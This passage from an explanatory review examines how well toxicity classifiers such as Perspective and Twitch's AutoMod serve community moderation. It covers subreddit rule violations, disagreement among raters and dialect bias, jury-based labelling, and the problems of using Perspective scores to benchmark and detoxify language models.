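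The Perspective result may overstate the model's performance. A moderator does not know in advance whether a new comment is spam, hate speech or off-topic, so they could not choose the best threshold for it. Removed comments also made up nearly 40% of the dataset, far more than in an ordinary subreddit. This higher share inflates precision, as it did for the enriched Wikipedia data.

The researchers also trained models on all the types of violation. They gave some models only the comment, and gave others the comment plus the earlier conversation, the subreddit's name, or both. The best model had an average macro F1 of 0.79, nearly 50% higher than the baselines without context.

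The subreddit's name improved detection more consistently than the earlier conversation did. It raised F1 for incivility by 8 percentage points. The conversation barely helped with incivility or harassment, but it improved detection of format and content violations. In one example, a user asked where to buy something and then replied to their own question with a link. The link alone might look like a formatting error, but the two messages together look like an advertisement.

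Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning which rule each subreddit's moderators tend to cite, as with the insult in r/classicwow, rather than how each subreddit defines incivility. The researchers found that the subreddit's name had corrected 154 of the harassment model's false positives, and moderators had removed 106 of those comments for incivility. Learning which rule moderators cite helps a model give the right reason for a removal, but it is not evidence that communities disagree about what to remove.

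### Models for each rule

Cao, Domingo and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need*, looked for a model that could enforce each of the 41 text-related rules of three subreddits, r/Atheism, r/Movies and r/AskHistorians. Simple software could handle four of the rules, such as a ban on links to certain websites. For the other 37, the researchers searched Hugging Face and read the descriptions of the most relevant results.

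| Subject of the rule | Rules | A model fits as it is | A model needs changes | No model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Anything else | 30 | 6 | 13 | 11 |

The rules that no model covered included r/Atheism's ban on proselytising and r/AskHistorians' ban on homework questions. Some of the models that needed changes fit their rules poorly. The best candidate for detecting plagiarism, for instance, was trained to recognise computer-paraphrased text, whereas people on Reddit may copy from almost anywhere.

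A model with a suitable description did not always work well. Cao and colleagues tested two of the six models that seemed to fit rules unrelated to toxicity. The sexual content model found 92% of the violations in their test data, but only 57% of its flags were correct. The joke detector found 45% of the jokes, and 56% of its flags were correct.

General-purpose language models are an easier option for moderators. Cao and colleagues tested two leading models of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2, on the 23 rules of r/AskHistorians. A moderator of the subreddit compiled 101 questions and 134 comments, with 11 to 13 clear violations of nearly every rule. Most of these posts came from r/AskHistory, a similar subreddit with different rules. The researchers asked each model whether a given post broke a given rule, and also gave Llama-2 a few examples.

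Both models had precision or recall below 70% for about half of the rules, and neither was consistently better. For the rules on homework and privacy, recall was as low as 27%.

These figures are rough. With only about a dozen violations per rule, a single comment changes recall by 8 or 9 percentage points. The moderator also gave each post only one label, for the most serious or relevant violation. A one-line joke breaks both the rule against jokes and the rule that answers must have depth, but only the first violation appears in the data. A model that correctly flagged the joke for lacking depth would apparently have been marked wrong, which would make its precision look too low. On the other hand, the test left out borderline cases, which are harder for both moderators and models.

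Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and Llama-2, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models moderators could use now would perform. Kachwala and colleagues' *PluRule* is a newer test that covers far more subreddits. Moderators' wishes for a model have probably changed less than the models have.

Cao and colleagues surveyed 11 of the 36 active moderators of r/AskHistorians. They showed them both models' precision and recall for each rule and asked whether they would use the tool. In most cases, the majority would accept a model if both figures were above 70%. They considered neither model good enough for six rules:

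- homework
- privacy
- whether a question is within the subreddit's scope
- partial answers
- digressions
- the use of sources

For the other 17, the majority would use at least one of the models. Some moderators would accept even a mediocre tool because, as one put it, "any help is better than no help." Another explained that a tool with many false alarms would still draw attention to comments worth checking, while one that flagged little but was usually right would leave moderators fewer decisions to make. Moderators would need to know which kind of error to expect.

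The moderators disagreed about which errors matter most. On average, they wanted high recall for complicated rules, such as the ban on plagiarism, and high precision for simple ones, such as the ban on jokes. But one moderator argued that a plagiarism detector would have to be right nearly every time, because checking a suspected plagiarist is slow, whereas a joke detector should catch most jokes. This seems sensible, because moderators can dismiss a false alarm about a joke at a glance. Cao and colleagues suggest letting moderators adjust the balance between precision and recall. For three rules, including the one on sources, at least three of the moderators would not use a model.

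The study gives every rule equal weight, however often people break it. Seven of the 37 rules (19%) concern toxicity, but toxicity could take up a larger or smaller share of the moderators' work. Fiesler and colleagues' count of rules has the same limitation. The 55% figure from *NormVio* is a better guide to the workload if the removals in the dataset are typical.

### Removals that nobody explained

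These removals may not be typical, because *NormVio* includes only those that a moderator publicly explained by citing a rule. Moderators have more reason to explain a formatting error, which the person can correct before posting again, than to reply to someone who has just used a racial slur. The dataset therefore probably undercounts abuse, and the true share of incivility and hate speech may be well above 55%. Moderators may also seldom explain spam removals, which could offset some of this effect.

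A pilot study in the paper partly addresses this concern. The mix of violations was almost the same whether moderators had cited a rule or the researchers had to infer one from what the moderators wrote. But moderators had written something in both cases, so the comparison does not cover silent removals.

The archive introduces a similar bias. The researchers could not recover the text of another 20,727 comments that moderators had removed. Rajadesingan and colleagues, who also relied on Pushshift, could not recover 57% of removed comments. More than 90% of those missing comments had been removed within 30 seconds, usually too quickly for a person to have read them, so AutoModerator probably removed them. If *NormVio*'s missing comments are similar, they may include many of the obvious slurs that both a word filter and a toxicity model would catch.

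Moderators also leave much abuse in place. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) looked for violations of the eight macro norms in 97 of the subreddits that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had studied. They used classifiers to select suspicious comments and paid crowd workers to check a sample of them. About 6% of comments in 2016 and 4% in December 2020 broke at least one norm. Moderators had removed only about one in twenty of these violations in 2016 and one in ten in December 2020.

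Even a perfect detector, one that flagged every violation in the 2020 data and nothing else, would have a precision of about 0.11 if researchers scored it against moderators' removals. About nine in ten of its correct flags would be counted as mistakes because moderators had not removed those comments.

Some of those supposed mistakes would be abuse that moderators never saw, and others would be comments they saw and chose to leave. Moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political comments and misogynistic or vulgar language. If they had overlooked violations at random, the removal rates should have been similar. Word filters and user reports could explain part of the difference, because they work better for some kinds of comment than others. But Park and colleagues also note that some subreddits explicitly permit vulgar or sexual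 comments, so the crowd workers' judgment sometimes differed from the community's.

### Disagreement within incivility

A developer of toxicity models could reasonably object that they were never designed to check the format of posts or find homework questions, and that moderators can use other tools for those tasks. Threats and slurs may also deserve more attention than their share of removals suggests, because they do more harm than a missing tag. Several of the moderators whom Cao and colleagues surveyed wanted high recall for urgent problems such as incivility, even if that meant more false alarms.

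The defence is weaker if researchers present toxicity detection as a general solution to moderation. It also does not cover disagreements about incivility itself, which a toxicity model is supposed to detect. These disagreements do exist, though there is less evidence for them than for communities enforcing other rules.

In the *NormVio* experiments, Perspective did almost as well on incivility as a model trained on moderators' decisions when both saw only the comment. This suggests that communities agree about much of what is uncivil, or at least that a model can learn little more from the text alone. The 8-point improvement from adding the subreddit's name could reflect local differences, though some of it probably reflects the choice of which rule to cite.

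The rules that Cao and colleagues studied give clearer examples. r/Atheism bans harassment and bigotry but allows any swear word. r/Movies lets people quote offensive lines from films if they use quotation marks. r/AskHistorians counts Holocaust denial as a breach of its civility rule, even though it can be expressed politely. A toxicity model with a single standard would probably be too strict for the first two subreddits and too lenient for the third. Changing the threshold would not help, because none of these communities simply wants a stricter or more lenient version of the same standard.

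Giving the model the subreddit's name is an easy improvement, but it works only if the model has been trained on enough removals from that subreddit. The model would not have learned to associate a new community's name with what gets removed there.

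## Why do paid raters and community members judge the same comment differently?

A rater and a community member may disagree about a comment because they understood it differently, or because they understood it the same way but applied different standards. If a player writes "you absolute monster" to a teammate who has just won the match, a rater who takes this for an insult has misunderstood it, and a sentence of explanation would probably change the label. If the player writes "fuck, that was good", the rater knows what this means but may think people shouldn't swear in public, while the other players don't mind, and explaining the comment wouldn't settle that disagreement.

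Raters who know the community, or who can see more of the conversation, can correct the disagreements that come from misunderstanding a comment. If paid raters and community members have different standards, someone has to decide whose standard the model should learn.

Careful raters can also misunderstand a comment. Sang and Stanton (2021) point out in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* that some hidden meaning follows a pattern an attentive reader can spot, as when a later remark shows that an earlier one was sarcastic. Other meaning depends on what readers already know or assume, so two attentive people can reach different conclusions from the same words. More time would help raters notice the sarcasm, but it wouldn't help them understand a joke that only members of a particular forum would get.

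### Missing context and in-group language

The moderators interviewed for *Needling Through the Threads* mostly described problems with interpreting comments. Their examples were gaming praise, emotional talk about sport, the jargon of particular shows and games, and comments about fictional events. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had people rate a post about a fictional character, whose writer hopes that Cersei "gets her ass handed to her". A rater who has never watched *Game of Thrones* might not realise that Cersei is a fictional queen.

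Despite false alarms like these, eight of the ten moderators who tried the tool found its toxicity features useful, and one described the score as a second opinion on comments they were unsure about. Moderators also often adjusted the threshold to suit their subreddit. Even so, one wanted a model that accounted for the community's vocabulary and what its moderators tend to remove.

Joking insults are even harder to judge, because raters seldom know whether the two people are friends. The setting and the target's reaction can also affect how offensive a remark seems, and a rater who sees only the remark knows neither. Sang and Stanton cite experiments by Cowan and Hodge in which people found a hateful public remark more offensive when the target argued back than when the target did not respond. The effect was reversed for remarks made in private.

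### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them. A 2019 study led by Maarten Sap found that models falsely flag text in AAE as toxic. Goyal and colleagues, who cite the study, report that Perspective was more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in AAE than to other comments. They also cite research by Gomes and colleagues in which Perspective was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. Drag queens often use insults affectionately, and a white supremacist can argue for segregation without swearing.

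Part of the problem probably comes from raters who don't speak the dialect a comment is written in. They may take ordinary words for obscenities, and a model trained on their labels will learn the same mistake. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting raters who speak African American English (AAE), or who understand that its features are not toxic in themselves. They also suggest prompting raters to think about dialect, as the 2019 study did.

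Recruiting raters by race may not be enough. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in AAE. This is weak evidence that race makes no difference, because one of the paper's two studies had only about 80 Black participants and five AAE posts, and the other had about 35 Black participants. But it suggests that a rater's race is a poor substitute for knowing how they understand the dialect. Sap and colleagues also note that views of AAE vary among Black people.

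Raters' politics made more difference. In the larger set of posts, conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. The gap in racism ratings was more than twice as large for posts containing a form of the n-word that many Black people have reclaimed. Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters may treat any mention of race as racist.

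Knowledge of racism and sexism does not guarantee fair labels either. Goyal and colleagues describe a classifier, trained on experts' labels, that flagged tweets as sexist nearly twice as often when they used language associated with Black Americans as when they used language associated with white Americans. An expert on sexism may not know how friends in a particular community use a word.

Reclaimed slurs cause a similar problem. All four models tested with *HateCheck* wrongly flagged most of its examples of reclaimed slurs. Forum members, unlike most raters, would often know whether the writer belonged to the group the slur targets. They might still disagree about whether anyone should use the word, but they would be disagreeing about standards rather than meaning.

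### What commercial filters do with sensitive words

Commercial filters make similar mistakes. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod, a chat filter on the live-streaming site Twitch that is unrelated to Reddit's AutoModerator. Streamers can set how strictly AutoMod filters each kind of message, and the researchers chose the strictest level for discrimination and slurs. They used automated accounts to send more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets to private streams they had created, and recorded which ones AutoMod blocked.

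| Dataset | What the hateful messages are like | Share that AutoMod missed |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real posts that raters unanimously considered offensive | 81% |
| DynaHate | Synthetic messages designed to fool hate speech classifiers | 59% |
| ToxiGen | Synthetic messages, mostly implicit hate | 93% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real messages, mostly without slurs | 94% |
| **All four** | | **78%** |

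These figures depend on raters' labels, so a streamer might accept some of the missed messages. This can't explain much of the result for SBIC, where the raters were unanimous.

Shukla and colleagues then took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod blocked all 110. The messages were already hateful before the change, so AutoMod evidently relied on the slurs.

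AutoMod also blocked harmless messages that contained sensitive words, although Twitch's guidelines allow people to use such words in an empowering way. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive words or phrases and had GPT-4o, a language model, write educational or supportive messages containing them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these messages at the "some filtering" level and 98.5% at the maximum level. It also held back a message that said all LGBTQ people should live freely, but allowed one from somebody who found trans students gross and so wanted them in a separate class.

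The researchers chose the words because they were sensitive, so the 89.5% figure is not AutoMod's false alarm rate in ordinary chat. AutoMod blocked about 16% of the non-hateful comments in the four datasets. But the sensitive messages are the ones that matter to an LGBTQ streamer whose viewers talk about their own lives. The streamer could allow particular words, but Shukla and colleagues point out that abusers could then use them too.

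Better technology would improve moderation on Twitch. Shukla and colleagues gave seven openly available language models Twitch's guidelines and asked them to classify messages. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, compared with 0.34 for AutoMod. None had been trained on Twitch moderators' decisions, so much of the gap seems to exist because AutoMod interprets meaning poorly, rather than because streamers have unusual standards.

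The problem extends beyond Twitch. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, tested commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's. According to Shukla and colleagues, most of these services missed too much implicit hate, wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, counter-speech, and educational or supportive messages, and often relied on words that name a group, such as "black". A support forum using one of these services might therefore lose some of its most useful conversations while politely worded attacks stay up.

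### Raters' experience and politics

Even when the meaning is clear, raters differ in what they consider toxic. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or the anonymous forum 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of them.

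Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each characteristic of a rater affected the odds of rating a comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other characteristics constant:

| Rater | Compared with | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Considers religion very important | Considers it not important | 1.84 times |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 times |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 times |
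| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 times |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 times |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 times |
| Conservative | Liberal | No significant difference |
| Woman | Man | No significant difference |
| Has witnessed toxic content aimed at others | Has not | 0.78 times |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a rater who is not LGBTQ+ has a 25% chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater would have a chance of about 35%. The effect is substantial, but many LGBTQ+ raters would still be more lenient than many raters who are not.

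These odds show how often each group calls comments toxic, but not which comments. Very religious and LGBTQ+ raters are both stricter than average, but they may well object to different things. Sap and colleagues provide better evidence of what each group objects to because they separated posts by type. In one of their studies, 641 people rated 15 posts, and in the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post.

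In the first study, conservative participants found anti-Black posts less offensive than liberal participants did, but posts with swear words more offensive. These differences could cancel out in a mixed collection of comments, which may be why Kumar and colleagues found no overall difference between conservatives and liberals. The two groups can therefore rate similar shares of a dataset as toxic, even though the balance of conservative and liberal raters changes which comments count as toxic.

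Beliefs about race had a stronger effect than party politics. Sap and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure beliefs such as the denial of racial inequality. Participants who scored higher found the anti-Black posts less racist, with a correlation of -0.57. Black participants rated these posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59). For this kind of post, a rater's beliefs evidently predict the rating better than the rater's race does.

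Goyal and colleagues tested the effect of raters' identity more directly. They had three groups of American raters label the same comments from Civil Comments, many of which mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. One group was African American, one was LGBTQ, and one was neither. All had to pass a screening test, which left out ambiguous examples about the two identities so that raters would not learn a "correct" answer from it. Identity still made a statistically significant difference to the labels.

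The effect of a rater's identity can differ between datasets. Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference between women and men, but Goyal and colleagues note that women gave lower toxicity ratings on average in Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia data. Greater familiarity with abuse also does not always make raters stricter. Goyal and colleagues cite a study by Waseem in which amateurs were more likely than feminist and anti-racist activists to mislabel content as sexist or racist.

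All these studies compare raters with each other, not with members of the communities where the comments appeared. An LGBTQ+ rater on Mechanical Turk might judge an insult on 4chan toxic but accept the same word in a forum for gay men. The studies show that people apply different standards, but they give only indirect evidence of how a particular community's standard differs from the raters'.

Some wrong flags come from the model rather than the raters. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though none of the people who rated it in Kumar and colleagues' survey found it toxic. Among 100 comments that Perspective scored much higher than the raters did, 82% contained profanity that the raters did not find toxic. When it scored comments much lower, the most common reason was a missed attack on women, LGBTQ people or another minority. A community could therefore agree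 with the average rater and still find that the model misjudges its members' comments.

### What a majority vote hides

Most evaluations compare a model's output with the majority label. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, a model that flags it is scored as fully correct, although the other four raters would consider the flag a mistake.

When raters disagree about a comment, some may have clicked the wrong button. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) try to separate these mistakes from real differences of opinion by estimating how each rater would most often answer if they could label the comment many times without remembering their earlier answers.

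Civil Comments contains more than 100,000 repeated labels, where a rater saw the same comment more than once, and these can be used to estimate how often raters slip, meaning they give an answer that doesn't match their own view. If each answer has a chance *p* of being a slip, a rater contradicts themselves when exactly one of two answers is a slip, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). On comments where 55% to 60% of raters agreed, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a *p* of about 0.18.

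Some votes reflect raters' real opinions, and others are slips. If *t* is the share of raters who really think the comment is toxic, and *p* is the chance that a rater votes against their own opinion by mistake, the expected share of toxic votes is *t*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *t*)*p*. For the comment with six toxic votes out of ten, setting this equal to 0.6 with *p* = 0.176 gives *t* = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 0.65.

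| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 100% | 0% |
| Votes | 60% | 40% |
| Estimated opinions, without slips | 65% | 35% |

Gordon and colleagues report 54% and 28% for this example because they exclude the other 18% as slips. The ratio is nearly the same, so about a third of raters would still disagree with the label after the correction. If the comment is banter and only those raters recognise it, the majority vote discards the judgments that would be most useful for moderating a gaming forum.

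The correction makes a large difference to published results. Gordon and colleagues trained a popular type of model on Civil Comments and measured how often it scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one. It did so 97% of the time when measured against the majority labels, but only 73% when measured against the estimated opinions of individual raters. Recall also fell, from 0.83 to 0.50.

A better model could not have helped much. Even a model that always matched the majority would have a recall of only 0.49, because about half of the individual judgments that a comment was toxic came from raters who were outvoted. When the task was to pick which meaning a word had in a sentence, a model that matched the majority would agree with individual raters 99.7% of the time.

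The method gives only an estimate. To check it, Gordon and colleagues used 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, and treated each person's most frequent answer as their real opinion. The correction closed about 27% of the gap between measured accuracy and accuracy based on those opinions. It also cannot recover opinions that no rater held. If none of the ten raters knew that players used a phrase as a compliment, there would be no disagreement to correct.

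### Personal thresholds and chosen juries

Kumar and colleagues first chose a single Perspective threshold for everybody by maximising F1. The resulting classifications matched what people said they wanted to see in 37% of cases. When they gave each person a separate threshold, average accuracy rose to 68%, which they report as an 86% improvement relative to the original 37%.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. At the single threshold, only 35% of the flags were correct, so a program that flagged nothing would have been more accurate, probably around 60%. Kumar and colleagues also appear to have chosen and tested each person's threshold on the same 20 ratings, which would exaggerate the benefit. For about a fifth of participants, the best threshold was zero, which flags every comment.

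Thresholds for whole groups helped much less. Separate thresholds by age improved accuracy by at most 21%, and separate thresholds for LGBTQ+ people and others did not improve it. People in the same demographic group evidently differ too much for one threshold to suit them all. Members of an online community might have more in common than members of an age group, since they chose to join and have learned its norms, but Kumar and colleagues did not test this.

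Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, offer a more flexible method, which lets a community choose whose judgments a model should imitate. They trained a model on Kumar and colleagues' data to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment. A moderator then specifies a jury, usually of twelve people. A forum for Black women might ask for eight Black women and four people of any background. The system works as follows:

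1. It randomly picks raters from the dataset who fit the description.
2. It predicts each one's rating, from 0 to 4, and averages the twelve.
3. It repeats this with many other juries that fit the same description.
4. It takes the median of all the averages as the verdict.

The system can also show how each juror would have voted, and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Moderators could use this to see whether the decision to remove a comment depends on who fills a few of the jury seats.

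The jury model predicted individual raters' scores more accurately than an ordinary model, which predicts the same score for every rater. On the scale from 0 to 4, the ordinary model was wrong by an average of 0.90 points and the jury model by 0.61. The improvement was greatest for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used only the raters' demographic groups was wrong by 0.81 points, so most of the improvement came from modeling individual raters.

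Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord, to design juries for an imaginary platform, and 16 of the juries were usable. The original raters were 74% white, whereas the moderators' juries had nearly three times as many non-white members. These juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The choice of raters therefore matters, but the study does not show that the new verdicts were better, because no members of a real community judged them.

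The jurors are also predictions of what crowd workers would say, and none of those workers need belong to the forum. A moderator can ask for jurors who are Black women but not for jurors who have spent two years in r/BlackPeopleTwitter, because the dataset does not record how long raters have spent in a forum. A community could address this by asking its own members to label comments and adding those members to the jury pool. This need not be much work, since raters in the original survey labelled only 20 comments each, but Gordon and colleagues did not test how many members a community would need.

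Before choosing a fix, moderators could check whether raters misunderstand the community's comments or hold different standards. They could collect comments that the model flags but members accept, and explain each one to a few outsiders. If the outsiders change their minds, the model needs more context or labels from raters who know the community's language. If they understand the comments but still object, better labels from the same people won't help, and the community has to decide whose standard to use.

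### Are members the best judges of harm?

Members may be wrong about how a comment affects other people. Everyone in a forum might agree that its jokes about immigrants are harmless, but immigrants who come across them might disagree. A model trained only on the members' judgments would learn to classify the jokes as harmless, even if they hurt people.

This objection is strongest when the disagreement is about standards. One post in Sap and colleagues' study reads "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The post contains no in-joke that an outsider could miss, and participants with more racist beliefs tended to find posts of this kind less racist. A forum full of people with those beliefs would probably label such posts consistently, but that consistency would be no reason to trust their judgment of how the posts affect Black patients or doctors.

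An outsider's objection to a comment has less force when the outsider has misunderstood it. If a player calls a teammate a monster and both regard it as praise, an offended rater is mistaken about what happened. Members know better than outsiders what was meant, and it would be odd to remove the compliment because a stranger might take it literally. Some cases fall in between, such as a slur that members use affectionately but that a newcomer from the same group finds painful. The members are right about what the speaker meant, but this does not settle whether the newcomer should have to put up with it.

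Juries can reflect this division. Gordon and colleagues describe an imaginary news-sharing site that reserves four of the twelve jury seats for people from whichever group an article concerns. A community could do something similar for comments about outsiders and rely on its own members to interpret banter among themselves. Jurors from the same group would still disagree with one another, and somebody would have to decide how many seats to reserve.

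## What went wrong when one toxicity score became the standard measure?

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Researchers soon began using it to label datasets, choose training text for language models and test the models' output. As a result, much of what researchers counted as toxic depended on one company's classifier, even in research that had little to do with moderating comments.

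In June 2017 the *New York Times* announced that Perspective would let it open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year, according to OODA Loop. By 2021 Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains why researchers also liked Perspective. The tool was free and fast, covered 18 languages, and returned a simple number. Jigsaw also published more about its model than most commercial providers do. Once well-known studies had used Perspective, other researchers had another reason to choose it, because they could compare their results with earlier ones.

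Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of research papers, followed up citations, and found 241 papers that used Perspective:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| One of the toxicity detectors being compared | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| The subject of a critique | 18 |

In 140 of these papers, Perspective was a tool for studying or building something else. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not get the full text of 57 papers they wanted to check.

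### Grading language models

A language model trained on web text can produce insults and slurs, sometimes in response to an innocent prompt. To measure how often this happens, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They chose 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale and cut every sentence in half. The test then works as follows:

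1. A language model receives the first half of a sentence and writes 25 continuations, each up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long.
2. Perspective scores every continuation.
3. The researchers record the highest of the 25 scores, and whether any of them reached 0.5.

The *expected maximum toxicity* is the average of each prompt's highest score. The *toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or above.

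For prompts that Perspective rated harmless, the five models in the study had toxicity probabilities between 0.44 and 0.60. This is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations reaches a toxicity score of 0.5. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, had a toxicity probability of 0.50, which is possible even if far fewer than half of its continuations were toxic. If each continuation has the same independent chance *p* of reaching the 0.5 score, the toxicity probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵, which equals 0.50 when *p* is about 2.7%.

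False positives accumulate in the same way. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of about 22%.

Other researchers adopted the test. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, used the prompts and Perspective to see whether more toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations. The test also became part of HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that ranks models and adds new models over time.

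### When the scores changed

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users could not keep using an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring the same *RealToxicityPrompts* sentences in February 2023.

| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts classed as toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
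| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

These counts show a 46% drop in the number of toxic prompts, though the paper reports 49%. Old model outputs also got lower scores. In a summary of the research for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62, even though the outputs were the same.

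A new model tested in 2023 would have looked safer than GPT-3 when compared with GPT-3's published score, even if both models had written identical text.

HELM had a similar problem after only about six months. It had scored each model when the model joined the benchmark, so its ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. In the ranking, where first is the least toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%. The ranking was still a fair guide to the least toxic models, which hardly moved. Further down, the scores were so close that a small change could move a model past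 several others.

The retraining also affected research on *detoxification*, making a language model produce less toxic text. A method called UDDIA had been published a few months earlier, with baseline results copied from an older paper. Rescoring lowered UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. Rescoring the baselines too made UDDIA look worse relative to them than it originally had, while an older method, DAPT, looked better.

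The newer scores may well have been more accurate, since developers retrain such models partly to correct biases. But Pozzobon and colleagues did not ask people to judge the rescored sentences, so they could not tell which version was closer to human opinion. They showed that scores from different dates are not comparable, and Jigsaw had warned that scores might change without notice. The paper recommends that researchers publish the text their models generate, record when they scored it, and rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones. A benchmark such as HELM could also keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever a model is added, to detect changes in the scoring tool.

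### What detoxification removed

Researchers also used toxicity scores to choose the text that language models learn from. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models on a large collection of web pages after removing those with high Perspective scores. The strictest filter removed every page that scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the collection. The researchers also filtered a model's output by having it generate up to four continuations and using one that a separate toxicity classifier rated harmless.

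Both methods worked well by Perspective's standard. For harmless prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.44 without detoxification, 0.17 with the strictest training filter, 0.05 with the output filter and 0.01 with both.

Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate samples of the output. The raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic, and their average ratings mostly rose and fell with Perspective's. But when Perspective gave a strongly detoxified model's continuation a score above 0.75, the raters usually judged it harmless. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

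When a detoxification method succeeds, the share of false positives among the remaining flags should rise somewhat. Suppose a model writes 100 toxic continuations, all of which Perspective flags, and Perspective also flags 20 harmless ones. If detoxification prevents 95 of the toxic continuations and none of the harmless ones, 25 flags remain, and 20 of them are wrong. Lowering the score further would then mostly teach the model to avoid harmless text, such as sentences about gay people.

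The strictest training filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, about as bad as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for text about actresses than about male actors, for text about ethnic minorities than about European Americans, and for tweets in African American English (AAE) than for tweets in white-aligned English, which is more typical of white Americans. A toxicity classifier built on the filtered model also performed worse, with an F1 of 0.73 compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model. Developers of moderation tools might therefore do better with a language model whose training data includes some toxic text.

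*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found similar losses with four other detoxification set-ups. The study compared harmless tweets in AAE with equivalent tweets in white-aligned English, and measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

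With another method, the researchers could vary the strength of detoxification. Perplexity was about three times as high for AAE as for white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Nobody would use a model at that setting, but crowd workers found that even at ordinary settings, detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in AAE.

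Hartmann and colleagues cite the study by Xu and colleagues as evidence that filtering with Perspective removes minority speech from training data. But Xu and colleagues trained their detoxification methods on raters' labels from Civil Comments and used Perspective only to select harmless tweets for the test. Welbl and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they did filter with Perspective. Xu and colleagues blame the labels, partly because raters misjudge African American English (AAE) and partly because many toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. If they are right, replacing Perspective with another classifier trained on similar labels would not solve the problem.

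The score could also misrepresent how a finished model treated speakers of AAE. When Welbl and colleagues gave their strictly filtered model tweets to continue, the toxicity probability from Perspective was 0.22 for tweets in AAE and 0.14 for tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters considered 2% of the continuations toxic for AAE and 4% for white-aligned English, a difference well within the margin of error. The two measures use different scales, and there were only 100 samples for each dialect. Still, Perspective's figures alone would suggest that the model was more toxic toward speakers of AAE, which the human ratings do not support.

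Welbl and colleagues also think a language model should generally avoid reclaimed slurs, even if members of the targeted group can use them safely, because a model has no identity of its own. This rule is sensible for a chatbot but bad for moderating a forum where gay men talk to each other, and using one score for both purposes hides that difference.

### A score with several meanings

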